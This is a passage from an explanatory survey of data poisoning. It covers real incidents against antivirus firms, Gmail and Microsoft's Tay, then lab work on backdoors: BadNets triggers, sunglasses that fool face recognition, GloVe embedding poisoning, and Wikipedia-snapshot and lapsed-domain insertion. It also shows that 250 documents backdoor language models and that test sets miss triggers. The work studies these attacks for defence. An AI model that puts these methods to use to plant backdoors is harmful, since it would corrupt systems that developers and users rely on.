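The Russian company Dr.Web did a similar test without issuing any false verdicts. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly altered harmless files to a testing laboratory and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway. A week later, half of all antivirus products did. Sharov's account suggests that mistaken verdicts could spread in the same way as deliberately false ones, although he gave few details of the test.

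### Harmless programs made to look malicious

An attacker could do more damage with files that people used. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malicious. Jia and Batchelder (2013) reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft's customers. Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's malware research, later told Reuters that many customers had called to complain about the printer software and that he took about six hours to find the cause. Microsoft released corrections within eight hours.

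Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, described how the attack worked:

1. The attacker took a harmless program and inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products used to recognise malware. He put them in a part of the file that holds resources such as icons, so they didn't alter the program's own code.
2. He uploaded the doctored file to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.
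3. Several companies flagged the file and shared it with others.
4. Microsoft's automated system took the file for disguised malware and wrote a signature for it. The system based this signature on code that the doctored file shared with the genuine program.
5. Microsoft sent the signature to its customers, whose software then flagged the genuine program.

A partner company copied Microsoft's signature and raised a false alarm too.

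Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 doctored files of this kind between 6 March and 12 April. From the end of April, someone uploaded about 2,000 junk files that appeared to test a different weakness. Microsoft recognised some malware by a short numerical fingerprint, and some of the junk files had the same fingerprint as known malware or a harmless program. If Microsoft had written a signature for a junk file that matched a harmless program, its software would have flagged that program too, which almost happened once.

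Other companies had similar trouble. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky Lab's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky (2015), wrote that his company's products had wrongly flagged three legitimate programs in November 2012: the game platform Steam, the messaging program QQ and a game centre from the Russian company Mail.ru. Over the previous months, the company had received several dozen doctored copies of these programs and stored them in its malware database. The false alarms began only when the makers released new versions, which Kaspersky's system flagged because they were too similar to the doctored copies. Months could therefore pass between the poisoning and the first visible error.

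AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that his company had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for around four years, with the last in early 2013. The waves stopped after AVG introduced filters for the samples. Avast found many doctored network drivers, including copies in different languages.

Four companies, each able to inspect its own systems, described much the same attack. Their statements are good evidence that somebody was submitting files designed to mislead antivirus software, but not of who did it.

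### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of attacking its rivals this way. They said that Kaspersky had secretly caused false alarms for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013, and that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They claimed that researchers had spent weeks or months studying rivals' software to find ways to fool it, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies that he believed were copying his technology.

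Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign against competitors. It said that the 2010 test was a one-time experiment with 20 useless files, that it had made the experiment public afterwards, and that the experiment could not have disrupted anyone's computer. Eugene Kaspersky called the Reuters story a mixture of facts and "pure fiction". Two weeks later, when Reuters asked about leaked emails, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that they might not be genuine and repeated its denial.

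The allegation rests mainly on the accounts of two anonymous people who said they had known about the operation. They declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft. The technique the two people described matches what Microsoft saw, but this is weak support. Batchelder and Jia had presented it at an industry conference in 2013, so anyone who had followed the conference could have described it.

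Batchelder told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because the industry needed to fix the weakness regardless of who was responsible. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted some fun. Antivirus companies discussed the attacks at a private meeting in 2013. According to Eugene Kaspersky, some participants suspected another antivirus company, while others thought a powerful attacker might be learning how to get malware past the main products. Nobody publicly established who was responsible.

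### Whether an antivirus database is a learned model

Researchers and companies used the word "poisoned" for these attacks, but the affected systems differed from the spam filters and neural networks discussed elsewhere. The attacks involved three mechanisms, some more like machine learning than others.

Copying a verdict involves the least learning. A company that flags a file because ten rivals do is following a fixed rule, and a false verdict affects only that file. The false verdict becomes data poisoning if the company also trains a classifier with it as a label, which can change how the classifier treats other files.

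Microsoft's signature generator was closer to machine learning. It derived a general rule from example files, and a bad example caused it to flag files that the attacker had never submitted. The Autograph and Polygraph programs, which researchers had attacked in the laboratory years earlier, also wrote detection rules from examples. But Batchelder and Jia described Microsoft's system as automation, not as machine learning, and their slides don't mention a model with parameters fitted to data.

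Kaspersky's comparison of new files with stored ones resembles nearest neighbour, a simple learning method that stores labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one. Training it only involves adding examples, so one wrongly labelled file can change the result for every similar file. The company did not say whether its system worked exactly like this.

The attacks on Microsoft and Kaspersky were poisoning in a broad sense, because the attacker supplied examples that changed how the systems treated other files. They show that strangers could do this at large companies and affect many customers, but not how a statistical classifier trained on millions of files would have responded to a few hundred bad ones. Microsoft specialists later cited the 2013 attack in slides for a 2018 talk at Black Hat, a security conference, when discussing how to protect machine-learning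 defences.

These systems were also easier to repair than a large model. Microsoft could find the signature that caused a false alarm and withdraw it. It later changed its software to recognise doctored harmless files and restricted the kind of signature it would write for them. It also stopped giving files "credit" just because other products had detected them.

### "Not spam" reports at Gmail

Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, described attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). The filter certainly used learned classifiers. He wrote that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to accept similar messages. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

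This case meets the standard better than the others. Gmail combined several defences, including a large linear classifier and a neural network, and the attackers tried to corrupt the labels Google used to train them. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, this was a causative integrity attack. Bursztein had access to information about the attacks, but no outsider has checked his account.

Bursztein called these incidents attempts and did not say how much spam got through because of them, how many reports the spammers submitted, or what share of the training data those reports made up. The incidents therefore show that spammers considered poisoning worth trying, but not that it worked. They also do not show how often attempts went unnoticed, since Google could count only those it saw.

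The attempts also took place after the early 2010s, but spammers were already using the same tactic then, as Ramachandran and colleagues reported in 2011. Large mail services probably faced repeated attempts throughout the decade, though this does not show how well their filters withstood them. By 2018, Bursztein was advising developers to limit any one user's share of the training data and to compare each new classifier with the previous one before release. An earlier service without such checks would have been easier to poison, and its operators would have been less likely to notice.

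Bursztein also warned about people who use feedback to harm others. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. The ratings would have poisoned a model only if the stores trained one on them, rather than just averaging them into a score.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman and talked to people on Twitter and two messaging services. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, including some that denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline that evening.

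Microsoft's first explanation suggested that Tay had learned this behaviour. Ingram (2016) quoted a company statement that called Tay a machine-learning project and added, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee, a vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March and acknowledged that the company had overlooked the possibility of this specific attack. Microsoft did not clearly say in any of these statements whether users had changed Tay's model or only found a way to make it post their words.

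Many later accounts treat the Tay case as poisoning. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from the public MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users skewed this data with offensive language. An article from the Future of Life Institute says that Tay first repeated offensive messages and then learned to produce them without prompting.

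The main evidence against this interpretation is that users could tell Tay "repeat after me", and it would post whatever they wrote next. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced how this command spread. 4chan users began trying to provoke Tay at about 11:00 on the first day, but the blog found no sign that they had poisoned it in the first few hours. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered the command, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. Screenshots of the results then spread without the requests that had produced them, so Tay seemed to have generated the messages itself.

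The blogger at first claimed that Tay also learned from the text it repeated and reused it in later conversations. He withdrew the claim within hours because he could find no example. He had no access to Tay's code and relied on public posts, so he could easily have missed some examples.

Press reports noted that Tay had made some offensive replies without being given the command to repeat. The blog's author found one himself, a bizarre sentence about Hitler and the comedian Ricky Gervais, and thought Tay had probably assembled it from its original training text. In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Smerity went further. He showed that one apparently witty reply copied a tweet from a month earlier, and argued that many of Tay's worst messages were also near-copies of old text. If he was right, the fault lay in data that Microsoft had collected before the launch. Smerity thought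 it possible that Tay had not learned from its conversations at all.

Offensive replies could therefore have come from three sources:

| Source of the offensive reply | What would support it | Would it be poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay repeated a user's words | A command comes just before the reply | No |
| Microsoft's original training text contained it | Similar text existed before the launch | Only if someone had planted it on purpose |
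| Tay learned it from users after the launch | Tay says it unprompted to other people, and only after users have taught it | Yes |

Public tweets contain plenty of evidence that Tay repeated what users wrote and some that its original data was bad. The evidence that it learned from users after the launch is much weaker. A convincing test would compare Tay's replies to the same neutral questions before and after the attack, and only Microsoft could have done that. On the available evidence, Tay is a poor example of data poisoning, though it is probably the most cited.

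Smaller chatbots could learn bad language from users. The blog quotes an internet forum comment by a developer whose hobby bot became racist a day or two after he switched it on. He traced the problem to one hostile user in its logs. He left the bot running, and it improved as it learned from other people, but months later it still occasionally produced racist remarks. The comment is unverified, but the developer could inspect both the logs and the bot, which outside observers of Tay could not.

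### Later claims

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. According to the case study that PromptRiskDB reproduces, someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to create variants of a single original. Some variants didn't run, but antivirus products still classified them as ransomware.

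The original text, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee and states that the files poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to recognise this family. The AVID (2023) database also classes the case as "ingest poisoning" and places it at the data-preparation stage. The case study documents contaminated data, and its findings about the files are specific and plausible. But it does not name any model trained on them or report a change in any model's error rate, so the effect on a deployed model is an inference.

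Companies also use "data poisoning" for attacks that may not involve training data. Trend Micro said a case study it had submitted to MITRE ATLAS was based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" against an AI model in the cloud. In the same announcement, it reported finding 1,453 exploitable AI models in online stores of software. An attacker who replaces a finished model in such a store tampers with the model, not its training data. To count as a field case of data poisoning, a report like this would need to identify an actual victim and show that the victim's system trained on the attacker's data.

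Recent chatbots add further confusion because many search the web before answering. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from an attacker's page, it may have found the page through search. In that case its parameters are unchanged, and removing the page from the search results solves the problem. The model has been poisoned only if the developer trained it on the page. Switching off search and asking again can help distinguish the two, although a repeated falsehood could still have come from another page in the training data.

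### What practitioners reported

Surveys can reach companies that have never published an incident. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives*. Interviewees most often named poisoning as the greatest threat to their business, but 25 of the 28 organisations lacked suitable tools for securing their machine-learning systems. These answers measure concern, not how often attacks occurred. An organisation without the right tools might also mistake poisoning for an ordinary fault.

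Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. They found no organisational characteristic that predicted whether an organisation had faced a threat, but organisations that had faced one, or expected to, had more defences. Companies that have never noticed an attack may therefore be among those least prepared to notice one. In the early 2010s, well before either study, fewer developers had heard of poisoning.

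### The selection problem

Attacks become public only if somebody notices a fault, recognises it as an attack, traces it to the data and decides to publish. This is much more likely when an attack has obvious effects. Microsoft learned of the March 2013 attack because its customers' printers stopped working properly, and anyone could read Tay's tweets. But customers rarely complain about malware that their antivirus software misses, because they don't know it is there.

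If each attack independently has a chance *r* of leading to a public report, the chance that *n* attacks lead to no reports is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Number of attacks | Chance of no report if *r* is 50% | Chance of no report if *r* is 10% | Chance of no report if *r* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 13% |

These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If half of all noisy attacks lead to a report, an absence of reports is strong evidence that there weren't many. But if each quiet attack has a 1% chance of being reported, 50 of them would more likely than not produce no reports. Someone who first thought that 50 quiet attacks and none at all were equally likely should still put the chance of 50 at about 38% after seeing no reports.

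Microsoft's experience suggests that attacks can be unlikely to be reported even when a company is looking for them. After the March attack, its staff searched further and found evidence of several others they had missed. They also searched three months of records for signs that someone had used their software as a weapon. They found six suspicious events but could not tell whether any was an attack. Antivirus products raised false alarms for many innocent reasons, and companies often corrected them after only a few customers had noticed.

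Reports can also take years to appear. AVG had received bad samples several times a year since about 2009, but its former technology chief described them to Reuters only in 2015. Companies may keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations or to avoid helping attackers, while companies that sell security may have an incentive to publicize them.

None of this is evidence that quiet attacks succeeded. Poisoning a filter without anyone noticing takes some knowledge of how it trains, and the attacker may have to wait weeks to find out whether it worked. A spammer who could get through the same filter by rewording a message had little reason to bother. The record would also be almost empty if few people had attempted quiet poisoning.

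## Later experiments on the kinds of neural network used at the time

There is hardly any public evidence that anyone tried quiet poisoning on the neural networks of the early 2010s, so there is no way to tell from the record whether it would have worked. The attacks that researchers computed before 2016 targeted simpler models, so they don't settle the question either. But from 2017, researchers planted backdoors in neural networks, and several of their targets were designs and data sets that were already years old.

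These results apply to the earlier period because the date doesn't affect how a training program responds to its data. In 2017, for example, one group planted a backdoor in a type of face-recognition network introduced in 2014. They did this by adding 57 pictures to a collection drawn from videos that researchers had released in 2011. Anyone who had added the same pictures in 2014 would have got much the same result, even if nobody knew about the weakness then.

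This reasoning covers only the methods and data that the researchers tested. It doesn't show that attackers of the time could have got their examples into someone else's training data, that anyone did, or that attackers had thought of backdoors, although the simplest kind needs nothing more advanced than an image editor and a false label.

### How a network learns a backdoor

Suppose an attacker takes pictures of handwritten 7s, brightens one pixel in the bottom right corner of each, labels them "1" and adds them to the training data. The unmarked 7s still have the correct label, so a model can fit both kinds only by using the pixel to distinguish them.

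A linear classifier shows why this needn't harm ordinary accuracy. Let a positive score mean "1" and a negative score mean "7", and write the score as

$$f = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + v\,m$$

Here *m* is the brightness of the corner pixel, **x** is the rest of the picture, and *v* and **w** are weights set in training. When the program trains on a picture, it adjusts *v* according to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = m\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}$$

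where ℓ is the loss. If the corner is dark in every clean picture, then *m* = 0 and clean pictures have no effect on *v*. Only the marked pictures affect it, and they push it up until the classifier calls them 1s. If a typical 7 scores −3 and *v* reaches 5, a marked 7 scores 2 and becomes a "1", while an unmarked 7 still scores −3. A test set without marked pictures gives almost the same error rate as before. Rare words were easy to poison in SpamBayes for a similar reason, since the filter had little other evidence about them.

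A neural network has many layers and no single weight reserved for the mark, so training has to form a detector for the mark from the network's existing units. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that ordinary training can do this. They first checked that the bottom right corner was dark in all the original images of MNIST, the collection of digits also used in the 2012 attack on support vector machines. The network they trained was a small convolutional one of a standard design.

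In one experiment, researchers marked copies of all ten digits and gave each the label of the next digit up. The trained network then gave more than 99% of marked test images the label of the next digit up. Its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images. The researchers also tested all 90 attacks that make a network read one particular digit as another. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of marked images. Some filters in the first layer of the networks seemed to respond only to the mark.

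Gu and colleagues reported that the attack worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set, or several thousand images for MNIST.

#### Stickers on stop signs

Their second target was Faster R-CNN, a network published in 2015 that finds and classifies objects in photographs. They trained it on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. As the trigger, they added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs.

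| Sticker used as the trigger | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but this result comes from a single photograph.

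Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 percentage points, a decline that the average accuracy does not show. A developer who checked each type of sign separately, and knew how well a network trained on clean data did, might have become suspicious. The backdoor was harder to notice in the digit experiment.

*BadNets* also tests more than data poisoning. Its attacker trains the network and hands it over, so he can change any part of the training. In some of the digit experiments, the researchers had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work, which someone who only contributes pictures can't do. The scenario was realistic for developers who used ready-made networks from public collections such as the Caffe Model Zoo. Part of the attack's effect survived when the researchers retrained the final layers of a sign network on Swedish signs.

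### Sunglasses that unlock a face-recognition system

A second group, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), tested a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker knows neither the network nor the existing training data and can only add a few labelled pictures. His goal might be to make a system that controls access to a building mistake him for a particular employee.

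In one experiment, researchers trained a network called DeepID from scratch on about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, they took a photograph of one person, made five copies with slight random changes to the pixels, and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten trials, the network then identified the original photograph and all 20 new variants of it as the second person. Accuracy on clean pictures was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

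That backdoor works only for pictures very similar to the original. To make a trigger that would work for anyone, the researchers added a pair of glasses to pictures of many different people and labelled all of these pictures with the target's name. In some versions, they made the glasses faint in the training pictures by mixing 20% of the glasses with 80% of the face, but used solid glasses when testing the backdoor.

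| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph | 5 | 100% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 57 | About 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses, faint in training | 57 | 7% |
| Medium black-framed glasses, faint in training | 115 | 22% |
| Any of the glasses tested, faint in training | 577 | Over 90% |

Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 97.5% and 98.0% with either glasses trigger. Other glasses did not set off the backdoor, so an innocent user was unlikely to discover it by accident. Chen and colleagues thought the black frames worked badly because they covered less of the face than the sunglasses.

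They also tried real glasses on five friends. For each friend, they poisoned the network with 20 photographs of the other four plus some edited pictures. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for a 100% success rate on two of the five people. The attack never reached 100% on the other three, even with 200. Reading glasses worked less well, but after 80 poisoned pictures, at least 20% of the photographs of each person fooled the network.

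Fifty-seven pictures are only about 0.01% of this collection, but they would be roughly a tenth of those under the target's name, because the collection had about 470 pictures per person on average. They would also show other people, so anyone who looked through the target's pictures would probably notice them, however faint the glasses were. Automatic checks did less well. When the researchers removed the 5% of pictures furthest from the average picture, they removed none of the poisoned ones from the two kinds of attack they checked.

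A cautious developer in 2015 might have started from VGG-Face, a network already trained on other faces, and retrained only its last layer, which kept the earlier layers clean. This usually made the attack harder, though it made some triggers easier to use. The medium sunglasses needed 230 poisoned pictures to succeed 93% of the time, and a faint cartoon of Hello Kitty laid over the whole face needed 1,154. But five pictures were still enough to pass off one person as another, and a pattern of random dots worked almost every time with only 11.

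### Changing what a program takes a word to mean

Language programs of the period often began by turning each word into an embedding, a list of at most a few hundred numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The two best-known methods, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), compute embeddings from which words occur near one another in a large body of text. The text is unlabeled, so an attacker doesn't need to control labels.

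Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, worked out how to place a chosen word near any other. For GloVe, training makes the numbers for two words *u* and *v* approximately satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{c}_v \approx \max\{\log C_{uv} - b_u - b'_v,\; 0\}$$

The two vectors on the left belong to the words. *C*<sub>uv</sub> measures how often the words occur close together, with nearer pairs counting for more, and the *b* terms reduce the scores of common words. Because of the logarithm, the first few occurrences matter most. Raising *C*<sub>uv</sub> from 1 to 11 adds 2.4 to the logarithm, while raising it from 10,000 to 10,010 adds 0.001.

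Two words can also end up close together because they appear in similar company. "Terrible" and "horrible" rarely occur side by side, but writers use them with the same other words. The attack uses both effects:

1. The attacker chooses a word to move and a target word to move it towards.
2. A program searches for the smallest increases in the counts that would bring the two together.
3. It turns these into short strings of up to 11 words. Some contain only the two words, and others surround the first word with words that often accompany the target.
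4. The attacker adds the strings to the text, and the victim trains on it as usual.

The researchers tested this on a full copy of English Wikipedia downloaded in January 2018, using 100 random pairs of fairly common words. They measured where the moved word ranked among the target's nearest neighbours.

| Method | Limit on added strings | Median rank before | Median rank after | Pairs in which the word reached the top ten |
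|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1,250 | 192,073 | 2 | 72 |
| word2vec | 1,250 | 182,550 | 37 | 35 |
| word2vec | 2,500 | 182,550 | 10 | 49 |

An attacker with only a random tenth of Wikipedia did about as well against GloVe as one with all of it, so an attacker didn't need to know exactly what the victim trained on.

The change also affects programs that rely on the embeddings. In one test, a job applicant put a meaningless string in his résumé, disguised as a Twitter name, and poisoned Wikipedia so that the string became the nearest neighbour of a term such as "iOS". The attack on GloVe needed 661 added strings on average and succeeded for 94% of the terms. A search engine that added each term's nearest neighbour to the query then usually ranked his résumé first, instead of around 88th. In another test, the largest attack cut the number of company names that a program recognised in a set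 of posts from 12 to 6. The program's overall score changed by less than 0.01.

The methods are from 2013 and 2014, though the text is a few years newer. The added strings were mostly gibberish, and filtering with a language model released in 2019 could remove 80% of them but would also discard 20% of the genuine text. Schuster and colleagues got round such filtering by building their strings from phrases already present in the text. But they inserted the strings into their own copy of Wikipedia. A real attacker would have had to make hundreds of edits that survived until somebody copied the site for training.

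### Getting poisoned data into other people's collections

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that this may not keep vandalism out of training data, because developers train on copies of the whole site that Wikipedia issues at regular intervals. The copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, and a published record showed when it started. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before the program copied it, and the edit would stay in that copy after volunteers had removed it from the site. The researchers studied the process in 2022 and did not check whether the copying was as predictable a decade earlier.

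Attackers could also poison image collections by buying lapsed web domains. For copyright and storage reasons, some publishers released only a list of web addresses with a label for each, and users had to download the pictures themselves. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put any picture at the old address, and the list still supplies the old label. Replacing a photograph of a celebrity with one of a stranger in sunglasses, for instance, would have the same effect as mislabelling the stranger's photograph.

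Carlini and colleagues checked three lists of faces from the period, along with newer and larger lists of other images.

| List | Published | Pictures listed | Share on lapsed domains in 2022 | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32%, or about 190 pictures |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61%, or about 610 pictures |
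| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17%, or about 4,400 pictures |

Each list would have given an attacker more than the 57 pictures that Chen and colleagues needed. But those 57 were all labelled with one name, while the pictures on purchased domains would probably be spread across many celebrities. The attacker would have to choose a target whose photographs were on those domains.

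#### What an attacker could have bought at the time

The researchers looked up the domains in May and August 2022, so their table shows what someone could have bought then. An attacker in 2012 or 2015 would have found fewer lapsed domains. No one measured how many, but if domains lapsed at a steady rate, each of the three lists lost 0.5% to 0.6% of its pictures a year, and about 2.7% of PubFig would have been on lapsed domains by 2015. This estimate is rough because the true rate may have varied, and some lapsed domains were not cheaply available.

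A new list can also be vulnerable on the day it appears. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, on its release date in August 2022 and found that 0.1% of the images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000. The list had taken nearly a year to compile, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse. The older lists may have had the same problem, but nobody recorded it.

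The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. To check whether people were still downloading them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten lists and logged the requests for a year. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned nothing. Even PubFig had at least 15 downloads a month, more than a decade after publication.

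FaceScrub and later versions of PubFig included a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file does. A user who checked each download against its hash would have rejected any substituted picture. But the publishers did not supply a download program that made this check, and almost none of the programs that others wrote did so either.

Carlini and colleagues also searched two newer lists, from 2018 and 2021, for signs of a real attack. They looked for domains that had changed both owners and pictures. One domain in the older list met both conditions, but its new owner was using it to show advertisements. This is some evidence that the attack was not common on those two lists. They did not search the three face lists in this way, so the result is not evidence about those.

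### Whether size dilutes the poison

Many earlier results express the attacker's effort as a share of the training data. If a backdoor also needs a fixed share, larger models are safer, because they train on more data and the attacker has to supply more poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using language models, which learn to continue a text.

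Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 of them to the training text and trained 72 models, repeating each combination three times.

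The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, but they had about the same effect on both.

The linear example suggests one reason. Only marked pictures change the weight on the trigger, so a single pass through the data changes that weight once per marked picture, however many clean pictures there are. Souly and colleagues similarly suspected that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text, but they left this for further research.

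The same pattern held when existing models were fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well when mixed with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Training on clean examples can still weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once this worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, and its speed of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text with the clean text. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. They also did not test whether these backdoors would survive the further training that companies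 use to turn such a model into an assistant.

No developer in 2015 had a model like these, but the results remove one reason for thinking that the networks of that period were safe. An image network with tens of millions of parameters, trained on a million pictures, was not necessarily protected by the size of its training set. The results concern backdoors and don't carry over to every kind of poisoning. In Kloft and Laskov's traffic detector, for instance, the share of traffic an attacker controls limits what the attacker can achieve.

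### How much the results depend on laboratory conditions

Researchers who invent an attack can choose conditions that suit it. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced four published attacks on image networks and changed one condition at a time. All four were meant to be "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters pictures slightly and leaves their labels correct, using a computer to find the alterations as in the computed attacks of 2012 to 2015.

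Under conditions close to those of the original experiments, the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. They were much less reliable against ordinary training methods. When the researchers used the most common training algorithm and randomly flipped and cropped the training pictures, the success rate of one attack fell from 92% to 51% and that of another from 88% to 19%. A third attack's success rate fell from 69% to 18% against a more modern network. Some of the altered pictures, which were meant to be changed only slightly, were so distorted that a cat was no longer recognisable.

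Part of this criticism is weaker when applied to the early 2010s. Schwarzschild and colleagues objected that two of the attacks had been tested on variants of AlexNet, which no realistic victim would still use. But AlexNet dates from 2012 and was a leading image network for the next few years, while ResNet, the network they preferred, appeared only at the end of 2015. Their point about training methods does apply to the period, since AlexNet's designers already flipped and cropped their training images.

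The experiments of Gu and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues were not among the four. Their attacks rely on false labels and an obvious trigger instead of finely calculated changes, so flipping or cropping the images disrupts them less. Cropping can remove a single bright pixel in a corner, but it would usually leave sunglasses in the middle of a face. Even so, these attacks could be fragile too. One pair of glasses had a success rate of 7% and another about 90%, and a real attacker could not have tried several triggers on the victim's network first.

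*Humpty Dumpty* has stronger evidence, because its experiments varied the method, the settings and the attacker's knowledge of the text. Its attack on GloVe still worked when the attacker used different settings and only part of the text. An attacker could buy lapsed domains regardless of how a network trained, but the training would affect what they could do with the pictures. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the same percentage of poison could have very different effects in data sets of different sizes. They concluded that a percentage was a poor way to compare attacks, which fits what Souly and colleagues later found about document counts in language models.

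## Tests of whether developers could have noticed

Even a fragile attack can succeed if nobody looks for it. A developer could check for poisoning by measuring the model's accuracy, searching the training data or examining the trained model. Researchers have tested all of these checks, mostly by planting poison themselves and counting how much each check found. Such tests show how well a check works against attacks that somebody has already thought of. They show less about how well it works against an attacker who knows about the check and prepares for it, unless the researchers test that too.

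### Why accuracy misses rare behaviour

Developers judged a model mainly by its error rate on a test set. If a share *p* of all inputs contains a trigger, the chance that a random test set of *n* inputs contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For one input in a million and a test set of 10,000, this is 0.999999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99%.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Expected number in a test set of 10,000 | Chance that the test set contains none |
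|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

If one in a million inputs contained the trigger, a developer would need about three million test inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that did.

Including a few inputs with the trigger in the test set may not expose the backdoor either. Suppose a model normally misclassifies 1% of inputs, or about 100 in a test set of 10,000. That number typically varies by about 10 from one test set to another by chance. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor adds about ten errors and raises the error rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, which is within the normal variation. To notice the backdoor, the developer would have to go through the errors one by one and see that ten of the inputs had the same mark in the corner.

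These figures assume that the trigger occurs in ordinary inputs, which favours the developer. An attacker can choose a trigger that no sample of ordinary inputs will contain. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but the firm could still sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantees approval.

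A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data can also hide a backdoor, because it is likely to contain poisoned examples too. If these make up 1% of the collection, about 100 of 10,000 test examples will have the attacker's false labels. A backdoored model's answers will match those labels, so the developer will count them as correct. A model without the backdoor would appear to make about 100 more mistakes.

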